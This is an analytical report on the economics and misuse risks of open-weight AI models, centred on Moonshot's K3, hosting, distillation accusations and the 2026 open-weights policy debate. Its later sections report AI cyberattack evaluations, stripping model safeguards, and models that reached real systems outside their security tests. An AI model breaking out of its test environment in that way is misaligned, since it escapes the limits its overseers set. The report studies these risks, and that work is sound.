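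OpenAI's decision to keep Astra closed also suggests that computing power and serving experience aren't enough for a developer to remain the best seller of a model after publishing its weights. OpenAI has far more computing power than most hosts and a great deal of experience in serving models. It may also have other reasons for keeping Astra closed, such as safety. RedMonk thinks American developers hold back weights partly because they fear distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers.

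### Low prices, installations and apps

DeepSeek lets anyone host its V4 Pro model and relies on its own low prices. 李 describes the strategy as using open weights to win developers' trust while the API serves companies that lack the hardware to run the models. 李 argues that DeepSeek earns little for its size because it cares more about influence than quick profits. Investors still value it at about $74 billion, more than Moonshot, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

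Z.ai earned 74% of its 2025 revenue from installing models on customers' own systems, 李 reports. Its total revenue that year was 724 million yuan, or about $100 million, more than double the year before. Z.ai sells to businesses and governments, and its models run on Malaysia's national AI platform. Customers can download the weights for free, but many need help to use them. A government that wants its own AI system but has no engineers who can set one up has to pay someone to do it, and the company that trained the model is an obvious choice.

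Mistral also sells to companies and governments that want to run models on their own premises, particularly in Europe, where many want a supplier that isn't American or Chinese. Other firms can install the same models, but a customer that expects to use them for years may want a contract with the company that will train the next ones.

MiniMax earned $79 million in 2025, of which $53 million came from products built on its models, such as Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters, and the video generator Hailuo. A host that downloads a MiniMax language model doesn't get Talkie's users or characters. The remaining revenue grew faster, nearly tripling during the year to $26 million, judging by the growth rates that 李 gives.

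Z.ai and MiniMax were still small in 2025, and their accounts for that year don't show whether such businesses can pay for training models on the scale of K3.

### What the protective measures imply

| Measure | Example | What it suggests about the serving-cost argument |
|---|---|---|
| Licence limits | Moonshot's K3 | Moonshot expects hosts to serve the model well enough to make money |
| Delayed release | K3, Mistral Large 4 | Hosts could start taking sales almost at once |
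| Holding back the best model | OpenAI, Meta | Even a developer with plenty of chips doesn't rely on serving costs for protection |
| Very low prices | DeepSeek | A lead in serving can keep hosts away, but only if the developer accepts a low price |
| Selling installation and support | Z.ai, Mistral | Serving is hard for customers, who will pay for help with it |
| Selling finished products | MiniMax | The developer earns money from things that hosts can't download |

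Only DeepSeek and the companies that sell installation services provide much evidence for the argument. But DeepSeek's low prices may not reflect low costs, and any competent engineering firm can compete for Z.ai's installation customers.

Moonshot's licence is the strongest evidence against the argument, because the company changed its terms after seeing what hosts did with its earlier models. A developer that thought hosts were harmless would gain little by making them negotiate contracts, and these contracts expose Moonshot to American sanctions. But the licence would also make sense if hosts did Moonshot no harm and it simply wanted a share of their revenue. That may be closer to Moonshot's view, given how few chips it has.

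### When free models help to sell something else

Some companies release weights because they sell a complement, a product people use together with the model. When one complement gets cheaper, people usually buy more of the other.

Suppose customers pay $10 for a million tokens, of which $4 goes to the model's developer and $6 to the owner of the chips. If the developer gives the model away, competition cuts the price to $6. If customers then buy 70% more tokens, they spend $10.20, all of which goes to the owner of the chips. A company that makes both models and chips can therefore earn more by giving its models away.

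Some developers that publish their weights earn money by selling other products and services. Nvidia, which supplies chips to most companies that host models, is in the best position to do this. It publishes a family of models called Nemotron, and RedMonk argues that its hardware margins can cover the cost of developing them. IBM publishes its small Granite models and sells consulting and software to the businesses that use them. RedMonk thinks that Google and Alibaba build models partly to bring customers to their clouds.

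A cloud company benefits from publishing weights only if the extra work runs on its own machines, and anyone can take the weights to another cloud. Amazon reduced that risk with Ergo by tuning the model for its own chips, where it should run best at first. Matt Garman's remark about not giving away something that cost billions applies to a company that has to recover the cost by selling the model. Amazon can recover some of it by renting out computers, which makes Ergo's release less surprising.

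Alibaba sells its own Qwen models and hosts K3 under an agreement with Moonshot, which it partly owns. If customers prefer K3 to Qwen, Alibaba still makes money from hosting K3 and from its shares in Moonshot.

Meta's commercial reason for publishing weights is less clear. RedMonk observes that advertising profits can pay for its models, but this doesn't explain why Meta gives them away. Cheap AI might help advertisers make more adverts and users make more posts, but this link is much weaker than the one between models and chips. Meta also has little to lose. Patience points out that it has no cloud business and no sales force for large companies, so it would struggle to sell Muse Spark widely even if it kept the model closed.

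### Investors and the Chinese government

Moonshot and DeepSeek have no large business in chips, cloud computing or advertising. RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model" and doubts that companies like these can keep paying for new models indefinitely with revenue from older ones. For now, investors and the Chinese government cover part of the cost. Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May alone, about twice its annualised revenue in August. China subsidises its developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, through means such as an $8 billion national AI investment fund.

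Dependence on investors makes developers' behaviour harder to interpret. A company may publish its weights even if it loses sales, because a famous model helps it raise money. Moonshot's K3 made the front page of the *New York Times*, and the company's valuation rose from about $20 billion to $50 billion within months of its last round. *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027. To list, it will have to publish audited accounts, which may show how much it earns from hosts and how much from its own API.

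## What do competitors gain from published weights besides the right to host them?

A company with the weights can train them further and sell the result under its own name. A rival developer can also study how the model works and use it as the starting point for its own next model. High serving costs do little to prevent this, because a company that can train a large model can usually run one too, or pay a host to run it. Moonshot's accounts won't show how much other companies save by building on its models.

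### How Cursor turned Kimi K2.5 into its own product

Cursor sells a code editor with AI agents that write and fix software. It offers models from several developers, so when a user chooses Cursor's own model, another developer loses a sale. In March 2026, Cursor launched Composer 2, which it built on the published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor chose K2.5 as its starting point after testing how well candidate models predicted Cursor's own code and how much they knew about programming, and considering how well they would run in service. It first trained K2.5 further on next-token prediction, mostly on code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted coding tasks many times in simulated Cursor sessions and training reinforced what it did in the more successful attempts. Rush writes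 in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the resulting model, Composer 2, scored 37% higher than Cursor's previous model on a benchmark made from its engineers' real work.

Cursor also used open weights for experiments. It gave copies of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra training on code, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that were better at predicting code after the extra training received higher rewards during reinforcement learning. This was evidence that the extra training was worth doing on the large model.

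The next version, Composer 2.5, started from the same K2.5 weights. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. The Decoder reports that it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Cursor's benchmark for less than a dollar per task, while the closed models cost up to eleven dollars.

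A company's own benchmark is weak evidence, but Artificial Analysis also ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and second on cost per task, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Anthropic earns much of its money from coding, so Composer 2.5 threatens it more directly than another host selling K3 does.

Cursor built Composer 2 on K2.5 without having to run the model itself. After reports that it had used K2.5, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Fireworks AI hosted both the reinforcement learning and the finished product. In the statement, which Willison (2026) quotes, Moonshot called the arrangement "an authorized commercial partnership" but didn't give the terms. Moonshot probably lost few sales to Composer, since Cursor's users were mostly choosing between Composer and closed models.

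It is harder to tell how much the weights saved Cursor. The company says its own additional training used 85% of the computing budget for Composer 2.5. If that budget includes what Moonshot spent on K2.5, the weights saved Cursor only about 15% of the computing. But Cursor also avoided the delay and risk of training its first trillion-parameter model from scratch.

Cursor may not need Moonshot for long. It is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computing. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, two days after the release of Grok 4.6. Cursor (2026) describes that model as an early example of what the two companies can build together. K2.5 gave Cursor a competitive product while it gathered the money, chips and experience to train its own model.

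### Counting Qwen's descendants

Most companies and hobbyists that adapt an open-weight model start with a smaller one, and Alibaba's Qwen is the most popular choice. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 4.7 times the number for Meta's Llama, according to a passage that Constellation Research quotes. Google's models had 82,506. From January through July, people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day.

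Other counts suggest that developers increasingly build on Chinese models. Lambert and Brand (2026), who track about 1,500 of the main open models, found that total downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American models in the summer of 2025. That September, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were built on Chinese models, according to a Stanford analysis reported by The Decoder.

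Alibaba claims its models have more than 300,000 derivatives and more than 3 billion downloads, as reported by Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face recorded half as many derivatives and about 2 billion downloads. Some of the difference may come from ModelScope, Alibaba's own download site.

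Even Hugging Face's counts of Qwen derivatives are hard to reconcile. At about 200 new derivatives a day, Qwen would have had roughly 110,000 at the start of 2026, but Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* put the number above 113,000 in mid-2025. The two reports probably used different methods, so comparing them would give a poor estimate of Qwen's growth.

These figures don't measure commercial value. Many derivatives are the same model compressed to fit a smaller computer, and one of the largest sources is Unsloth, an account that publishes such copies. The figures count a weekend experiment as one derivative but omit Composer 2.5 because Cursor keeps its weights private, even though that model may have taken more sales from closed developers than thousands of such experiments.

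The counts also can't show whether Alibaba gains or loses from derivatives. Rai describes a cycle in which more users lead to more derivatives, which attract more users, some of whom then pay for Alibaba's cloud. But a derivative can also replace a Qwen model that someone would have paid Alibaba to run.

### Starting from another developer's work

Rival developers use each other's weights too. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a version of its R1 model, by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Because the two models share an architecture, a company that had written software to fine-tune Qwen could reuse most of it for DeepSeek's version. Alibaba's release therefore saved work for DeepSeek and for any customer switching to DeepSeek's model.

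Competitors can also borrow a developer's methods without using its weights. DeepSeek published an account of how it had trained R1 to reason. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* argues that this mattered more than whether R1 was the strongest model of its time, because many teams could now add reasoning to a model without training a massive one from scratch. A developer could publish its weights and keep such methods secret, so this gain comes from DeepSeek's papers as much as from its weights. Competitors can, however, learn a model's architecture from its weights and the code needed to run them, and Moonshot's work on vLLM also gave them its solution to caching.

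Tencent was one of the first large companies to put DeepSeek's R1 into its consumer apps, and it later moved, in Hugging Face's words, "from borrowing to building". Cursor is now doing something similar. In both cases, an open model let a company with many users offer a good AI product before it could train its own model.

Hugging Face, which hosts open models and benefits from their popularity, describes their influence but doesn't measure it. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much sooner a company can release its next model because it could study a rival's.

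### Copying a model through its answers

Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't fully protect it, because competitors can still use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. For example, a developer that wants its model to summarise contracts as well as Claude does could send Claude 100,000 contracts, save the summaries, and train its own model to produce the same text. Anthropic can't remove this risk while it sells access to Claude, because customers have to see the answers.

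Published weights make distillation easier, so competitors can copy a model faster and more completely. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and anyone who runs the model can record all of these probabilities. Cursor used such probabilities from its own model to train the extra layers that speed up Composer by drafting tokens. A competitor that buys answers instead usually sees only the tokens the model chose, which contain much less information, and it learns only about the tasks it asks about. It also needs a good model of its own to train.

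In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many ordinary customers would exceed, so such accounts are hard to spot individually.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and says they targeted skills including coding, tool use and computer use. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. This would give DeepSeek examples of reasoning to train on, even where Claude's answers didn't include any.

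If the accusations are true, copying was cheap. If each of Moonshot's exchanges produced 2,000 output tokens, at the $25 per million that Anthropic used to charge for Opus, the output would have cost $170,000. Coding exchanges are often much longer and the input costs money too, but even ten times that amount would be less than 0.1% of the $2 billion that Moonshot raised in May.

### What officials said about K3

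In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale" distillation of American models. He called for companies and the government to share information about such campaigns. A policy centre at Fudan University in Shanghai criticised the memo as an escalation of technology controls.

On 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched K3, Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Moonshot denies using Anthropic's technology.

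China's Ministry of Commerce said the American accusations lacked evidence. It argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after the American ones for distillation to explain them, and that many American companies, which it didn't name, had distilled Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation of the statement, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while calling the practice widespread in both countries.

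The ministry's point about timing partly holds for Fable. Export controls kept Fable 5 offline for about half of the five weeks between its release and K3's launch, so Moonshot had less than three weeks to use it, unless it had earlier access. That is probably enough time to collect answers for a final round of training, but K3's basic abilities must have come from somewhere else. The timing is not evidence against Anthropic's February accusation, which concerned older Claude models.

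The Trump administration has so far treated distillation and open weights as separate issues. It accused Moonshot of copying while continuing to support the release of open-weight models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Commercially, though, each makes the other more harmful to Anthropic. A closed competitor that distils Claude becomes one stronger rival, but if it then publishes the weights, every host can sell the copied abilities and companies like Cursor can build on them.

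### When does openness help a rival more than its developer?

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem with three companies and two periods. In the first period, an established developer, the incumbent, sells access to its AI model and decides how open to be. A deployer, such as a company making software for law firms, pays for access and adapts the AI model to its product. In the second period, another developer, the entrant, offers a competing AI model, and the deployer chooses between them.

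Openness here is a scale, which includes weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. It makes adaptation cheaper. If the deployer puts in effort *Q*₁, its cost in the first period is

*cQ*₁² / (1 + *η*₁)

where *η*₁ is the incumbent's openness and *c* sets how expensive adaptation is in general. More effort makes a better product, which customers use more. To keep the mathematics simple, Xu and colleagues let *Q*₁ stand for effort, quality and use alike.

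The deployer earns *θ* for each unit of use and pays the incumbent a fee *w*₁. It does best by choosing

*Q*₁ = (1 + *η*₁)(*θ* − *w*₁) / 2*c*

So a lower fee and greater openness both lead the deployer to do more with the incumbent's model.

In the second period, both developers charge the same low fee and are as open as possible, because they have no later competition to fear. The deployer's costs then differ in only one respect:

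staying with the incumbent: *cQ*₂² / ((1 + *kQ*₁)(1 + *η*₂))

switching to the entrant: *cQ*₂² / ((1 + *η*₁)(1 + *η*₂))

The term *kQ*₁ is what the deployer has learned by working with the incumbent's model, such as where it makes mistakes and how to phrase instructions. The number *k* is the strength of that learning, which makes staying cheaper. The term *η*₁ in the second line is what the incumbent made public in the first period, such as fine-tuning tools that also work with the entrant's model. It makes leaving cheaper. The deployer therefore stays if

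*kQ*₁ ≥ *η*₁

Putting in the deployer's best choice of *Q*₁ gives the greatest openness at which the incumbent can keep its customer:

*η*₁ = *k*(*θ* − *w*₁) / (2*c* − *k*(*θ* − *w*₁))

This limit is higher when the fee is low, because a deployer that pays less uses the model more and learns more about it.

### Harvest, Defend or Dominate

In this model, the incumbent can charge only a high or a low fee, and it has three strategies worth considering. With Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens up completely, earns as much as it can in the first period and lets the deployer leave. With Defend, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the deployer. With Dominate, it charges the low fee, so the deployer learns more and the incumbent can be more open than under Defend without losing the deployer.

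One of the paper's examples sets *θ* = 5, *c* = 1, the high fee at 2.5, the low fee at 0.5 and maximum openness at 1.5, all in arbitrary units. If *k* = 0.2, the deployer's effort under Harvest is 3.125 and the incumbent earns 3.125 × 2.5, or 7.81. The deployer's learning is worth 0.2 × 3.125 = 0.625, much less than the openness of 1.5, so the deployer leaves.

Under Defend, the incumbent cuts openness to 0.33. This makes adaptation more expensive, so the deployer's effort falls to 1.67 and the incumbent's first-period income falls to 4.17. But the deployer stays, and in the second period it raises its effort to 7.5 and pays the low fee, which adds 3.75 to the incumbent's income. The incumbent earns 7.92 in total, slightly more than under Harvest and more than the 7.16 it would earn under Dominate.

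The same calculation for weaker and stronger learning gives:

| Strength of learning (*k*) | Harvest earns | Defend earns | Dominate earns | Best strategy | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | Harvest | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | Defend | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | Dominate | 1.29 |

As learning gets stronger, openness falls sharply and then rises again. When learning is weak, the incumbent would have to become almost closed to keep the deployer as a customer, which would cost more than the deployer's business is worth, so it stays open. At *k* = 0.192, keeping the deployer becomes worthwhile, and the incumbent becomes much less open to do so. Beyond that point, stronger learning gives the deployer more reason to stay, so the incumbent can become more open again. Above 0.237, the incumbent gains by cutting the fee so that the deployer learns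 even more, which allows much greater openness.

So openness alone is weak evidence of a developer's position. A developer that publishes nearly everything may have given up on keeping its customers, or it may be confident that they won't leave. Its price is a better clue, since a developer that has given up would charge a lot and a confident one would charge little.

### If customers can take their experience with them

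Xu and colleagues also consider a deployer that can carry over part of its experience to the entrant's model. The cost of switching then falls by a further factor of 1 + *k̂Q*₁, where *k̂* is the strength of the learning that transfers. This makes it harder for the incumbent to keep the deployer, and the incumbent has to be less open if it wants to try.

A small amount of transfer makes a large difference. If we set *k̂* to 0.05, a fifth of *k*, in the last row of the table, Dominate earns only 7.18, while Defend earns 8.02. The incumbent raises its first-period fee from 0.5 to 2.5 and cuts its openness from 1.29 to 0.30. In this example, Dominate is never the best strategy once *k̂* exceeds about 0.018.

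Much of what deployers learn from one model probably transfers to others. Cursor's benchmark, artificial coding tasks and simulated sessions would work with another model. It also plans to use its data and training techniques on the model it is building with SpaceXAI. This is consistent with how often gateway customers switch models. But a law firm's software supplier might depend more on one model if it had spent months adjusting its instructions and checks to that model's mistakes.

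Transfer also matters for laws that would require developers to be open. With *k̂* at zero, an incumbent using Dominate would respond to a full-openness rule by raising its fee and no longer trying to keep the deployer, so the deployer would do less in the first period. This can leave everyone worse off on balance, which Xu and colleagues call the openness trap. In their example, the trap occurs only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range they study, and it disappears once *k̂* passes about 0.005, so the example gives little reason to expect the trap often.

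### The missing hosts

Xu and colleagues do not measure *k* or *k̂* for real companies, though they suggest how to. They also assume that the two AI models are equally capable. This leaves out differences in capability, which are the main reason customers pay for Claude. An entrant with a better model could win the deployer's business however much it had learned.

More importantly for the serving-cost argument, they leave out self-hosting, independent hosts and developers' serving costs. Their main example is Alibaba, which publishes Qwen models and also charges to run them. In their model, the deployer has to pay the incumbent's fee even when the incumbent is fully open. With real open weights, the deployer could download the weights and run them itself, or pay an independent host to do so.

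Adding hosts would change the results a great deal. Suppose that full openness includes publishing the weights, and that hosts then force the fee down from 2.5 to 0.5. Harvest would earn 2.81 instead of 7.81. Even with *k* at 0.10, the incumbent would earn more by choosing Defend and keeping the weights private (6.79), so it would close its model in the case where Xu and colleagues expect it to be most open.

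Harvest therefore works only if the developer can publish everything and still charge a high fee, which is the claim of the serving-cost argument. Within ten weeks, K3's hosts had cut their prices well below Moonshot's, so a developer relying on this strategy would have had to earn its money quickly or, like Moonshot, charge the hosts.

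## Does the cost of serving also limit misuse?

Whether a release hurts the developer's business is a separate question from whether it is safe. A developer could publish a model's weights, lose hardly any sales and still help criminals. People confuse the two questions because both answers seem to depend on how hard the model is to run.

An attacker only has to run K3 for as long as one job takes, while a host that wants to take business from Moonshot has to serve many customers well, every day, at a price close to Moonshot's.

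| | A host competing with Moonshot | Someone misusing K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed | At least 42 million output tokens a day to pay for 64 chips, even with well-paid coding work | Often very few, and at most 100 million per attempt in one official test |
| Affordable price | Moonshot's price or less | Far more than Moonshot's price, if the job pays |
| Speed and reliability | Customers leave if either is poor | A slow or interrupted run may still succeed |

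Commercial losses add up over thousands of customers, while a single successful attack can do great damage. K3 could therefore be too expensive for anyone except Moonshot to sell and still be cheap enough for an attacker to run. Conversely, an open model that sorts emails for almost nothing could take many sales from closed developers but be of little use to an attacker.

### How high costs could help

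K3 is too large for a criminal to run on a laptop. In Dell's catalogue on Hugging Face, Moonshot AI's page for the model lists only one compatible Dell server, which uses Nvidia's B300 chips. Anyone without such a server has to rent one or send requests to a host. Either way, they have to pay a company, which can close the account or give its records to the police.

If K3 runs in only a few dozen places, a government could also ask the companies running it to watch for attacks. Cost limits the scale of misuse, because someone who can afford one attempt may not be able to afford ten thousand.

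This protection depends on every host checking for misuse, because K3 has many hosts and an attacker needs only one that doesn't check. Hosts also have a commercial reason not to inspect prompts, since many customers want their prompts kept private.

### What $1,500 buys

At K3's list price, 100 million output tokens cost $1,500. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested what K3 could do with that many tokens shortly before its weights came out. They had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

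According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average and completed it in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. The strongest American closed models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best of them completed the attack in seven of ten attempts.

An attempt would cost $1,500 only if every token were output, but agents mostly resend cached text. A typical coding request costs 45 cents per million total tokens, and at that rate an attempt would cost about $45. With one success in ten attempts, each success would cost between $450 and $15,000 on average.

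Ten attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. The simulated network also had a planted way in, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But a break-in at a real company can be worth far more than $15,000 to a criminal, so the cost of tokens would deter few people who thought the attack might work.

Running K3 privately costs about the same for a job of this size. Writing 100 million tokens on a single eight-chip server like the one Umans tested would take about 50 hours and cost about $1,600 at $4 an hour per chip. The cost of renting many chips all year is therefore a barrier to selling K3, but not to using it for a few days.

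A private user also needs the skill to set up the model, which may be a bigger obstacle than the money. A small specialist company can do this. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular describes testing a copy of K3 that it hosted itself. It found K3 strong on self-contained technical tasks and especially good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

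Someone who wants written advice instead of an agent needs far fewer tokens, and $15 buys about 750,000 words from K3.

### Smaller models and falling prices

An attacker may not need a model as large as K3. In an independent evaluation cited by Lawfare, a website about law and national security, Moonshot's older Kimi K2.5 was competitive with the leading closed models of its time on structured security tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

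Some large open models, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, can run on a pair of desktop computers. A person who runs a model that way leaves no record with a host or a rental company, so the cost of serving gives no protection against misuse in these cases.

Prices also keep falling. By late November, competition between hosts had cut the price of 100 million K3 output tokens from $1,500 to $950. Zhang and colleagues measured a 70% yearly fall in the price of a given level of quality. At that rate, work that costs $1,500 today will cost $450 in a year and $135 in two. Developers that rely on high costs to keep a release safe don't control these prices.

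### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Attackers already seem to find open models affordable. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) advises organisations on defending against AI agents that attackers direct with ready-made software. Security teams originally built such software to test their own organisations' defences.

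Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency saw attacks becoming faster, more persistent and cheaper. The agency attributed this largely to the wide availability of the software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers presumably sell access to closed models, since access to open ones is cheap and legal. Attackers would therefore have had some access to AI even without open weights, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise open models caused.

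The NCSC also found that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This is reassuring for well-run organisations, but it also suggests that a cheap model well short of the frontier is enough for many attacks.

South Korea had a more serious case. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes breaches at several of the country's largest banks in late September and early October. It cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case suggests that a cheap model was good enough to help breach a bank, but it doesn't prove that the attacker needed published weights, because DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own API.

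K3's poor showing against closed models in July is also an outdated guide to what open models can do. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that an American developer tested Z.ai's newest open-weight model in September. The developer found it about as good at building complete software exploits as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee doesn't name the developer, and closed developers can benefit when open models look dangerous. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government agency that includes CAISI, judged the Z.ai model the most capable open model yet at cyber tasks.

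### Why safeguards are weaker on downloaded models

A closed developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that check prompts and answers, and watch accounts for suspicious behaviour. If someone finds a way around these safeguards, the developer can fix them for every user at once.

Someone who runs the weights privately faces only the refusals trained into the model. No provider checks the prompts or can close an account, and the user can alter the model. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

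Often an attacker doesn't need to remove a model's safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the test. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's potential for misuse only by prompting, so it regards its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

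Some safeguards can remain if most people use an open model through hosts, because hosts can run their own programs to check for misuse. But a customer can avoid these checks by switching to a host that doesn't run them.

### A release can't be undone

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* recounts how a disagreement over the severity of a security vulnerability led to the export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June. The American government couldn't take K3 offline this way. It could order American hosts to stop selling the model, but people who had downloaded the weights would still have them. Modified copies under other names are even harder to find.

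A developer that releases a model's weights has to judge the danger before anyone has used the model widely. If outsiders later discover that it is good at something harmful, the developer can warn people but can't repair or withdraw the copies. Outsiders may also make the model more capable by training it further or writing better software for its agents. A developer that is unsure about a model can keep it closed for a few months and publish the weights later.

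How long a model remains useful for misuse depends on the kind of misuse. An old model becomes less useful for breaking into computers as companies fix the weaknesses it can find. Biological weapons are a harder problem because defences such as vaccines take years to develop and distribute. If a model could really help someone build such a weapon, it would remain dangerous long after it had lost its commercial value.

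### The industry's letter

After K3's launch, the Trump administration considered taking action against open models. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026).

Two days later, 25 companies published an open letter defending open weights. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed it over the weekend. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August and credited Microsoft with organising the letter.

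Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) first argues on economic grounds that start-ups, universities and hospitals can build on open models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. It adds that competition lowers costs, and that customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

On safety, the letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outsiders can find and fix more faults when they can examine a model. It also warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

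Events support the point about closed models. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests during security evaluations over the summer. The claim about defenders is weaker, at least for now. In the same article, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A bank may hesitate to let an agent change its systems automatically, while a criminal has little to lose if an agent breaks something.

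### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered the letter on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control.

His greater worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or repression. That danger exists whether or not the government publishes the weights, since it could train a model in secret for its army. He also worries that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thinks open models may be riskier in this respect because nobody can monitor their use or recall them.

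Amodei argued that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would address neither worry, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This is persuasive about misuse, since a ban might stop a delivery company from using K3 for customer service, but a criminal gang abroad would ignore it.

He proposed three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He wrote that tests should also settle whether a given open model is riskier, since he doubts the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He admitted that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

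The same test could still affect open and closed developers differently. Suppose a model is dangerously good at biology. A closed developer could add a program that blocks biology questions, test the complete service again and perhaps pass. An open developer couldn't rely on such a program, because anyone running the weights could leave it out. The developer would have to make the model itself safe or keep the weights private. A fair test could therefore act as a ban on publishing some models, even though Amodei opposes banning open weights as a category. Anthropic's statement mentions research on modular training that might make open models safer, which would reduce this difference if it works.

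### Does Anthropic fear the competition?

On the All-In podcast, David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic of trying to restrict open models because it "doesn't want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He objected in particular to calling Chinese models tainted by stolen intellectual property. American companies such as Cursor build on those models, he said, so calling them tainted would hurt open development in the United States. In August, he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

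The serving-cost argument is a possible defence for Anthropic against Sacks's suspicion. Amodei said in his 2025 interview that openness made little difference to Anthropic as a competitor. If he was right and still believes it, Anthropic has little to gain from restricting open models, and its warnings are more likely to be sincere. If open models do take Anthropic's customers or force down its prices, the suspicion is more reasonable.

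By July 2026, though, Amodei had acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. Even a small effect on revenue could give Anthropic a motive, because one percent of its third-quarter revenue was $170 million, far more than a company needs to spend on lobbying. So the defence of "little commercial harm" works only if the harm is almost zero.

His proposals are mixed evidence about his motives. He opposed the ban that would have helped Anthropic most directly, and mandatory tests would take Anthropic time and money too. But chip controls and action against distillation would slow Chinese competitors such as Moonshot. Someone worried only about safety or only about sales might propose all three measures.

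The companies on the other side also have commercial interests. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD signed the letter, and so did hosts such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten. OpenAI and Google signed it too, although they depend on selling closed models, like Anthropic, so selling closed models doesn't determine a developer's position. OpenAI may have decided that signing would harm it less than being the company that refused.

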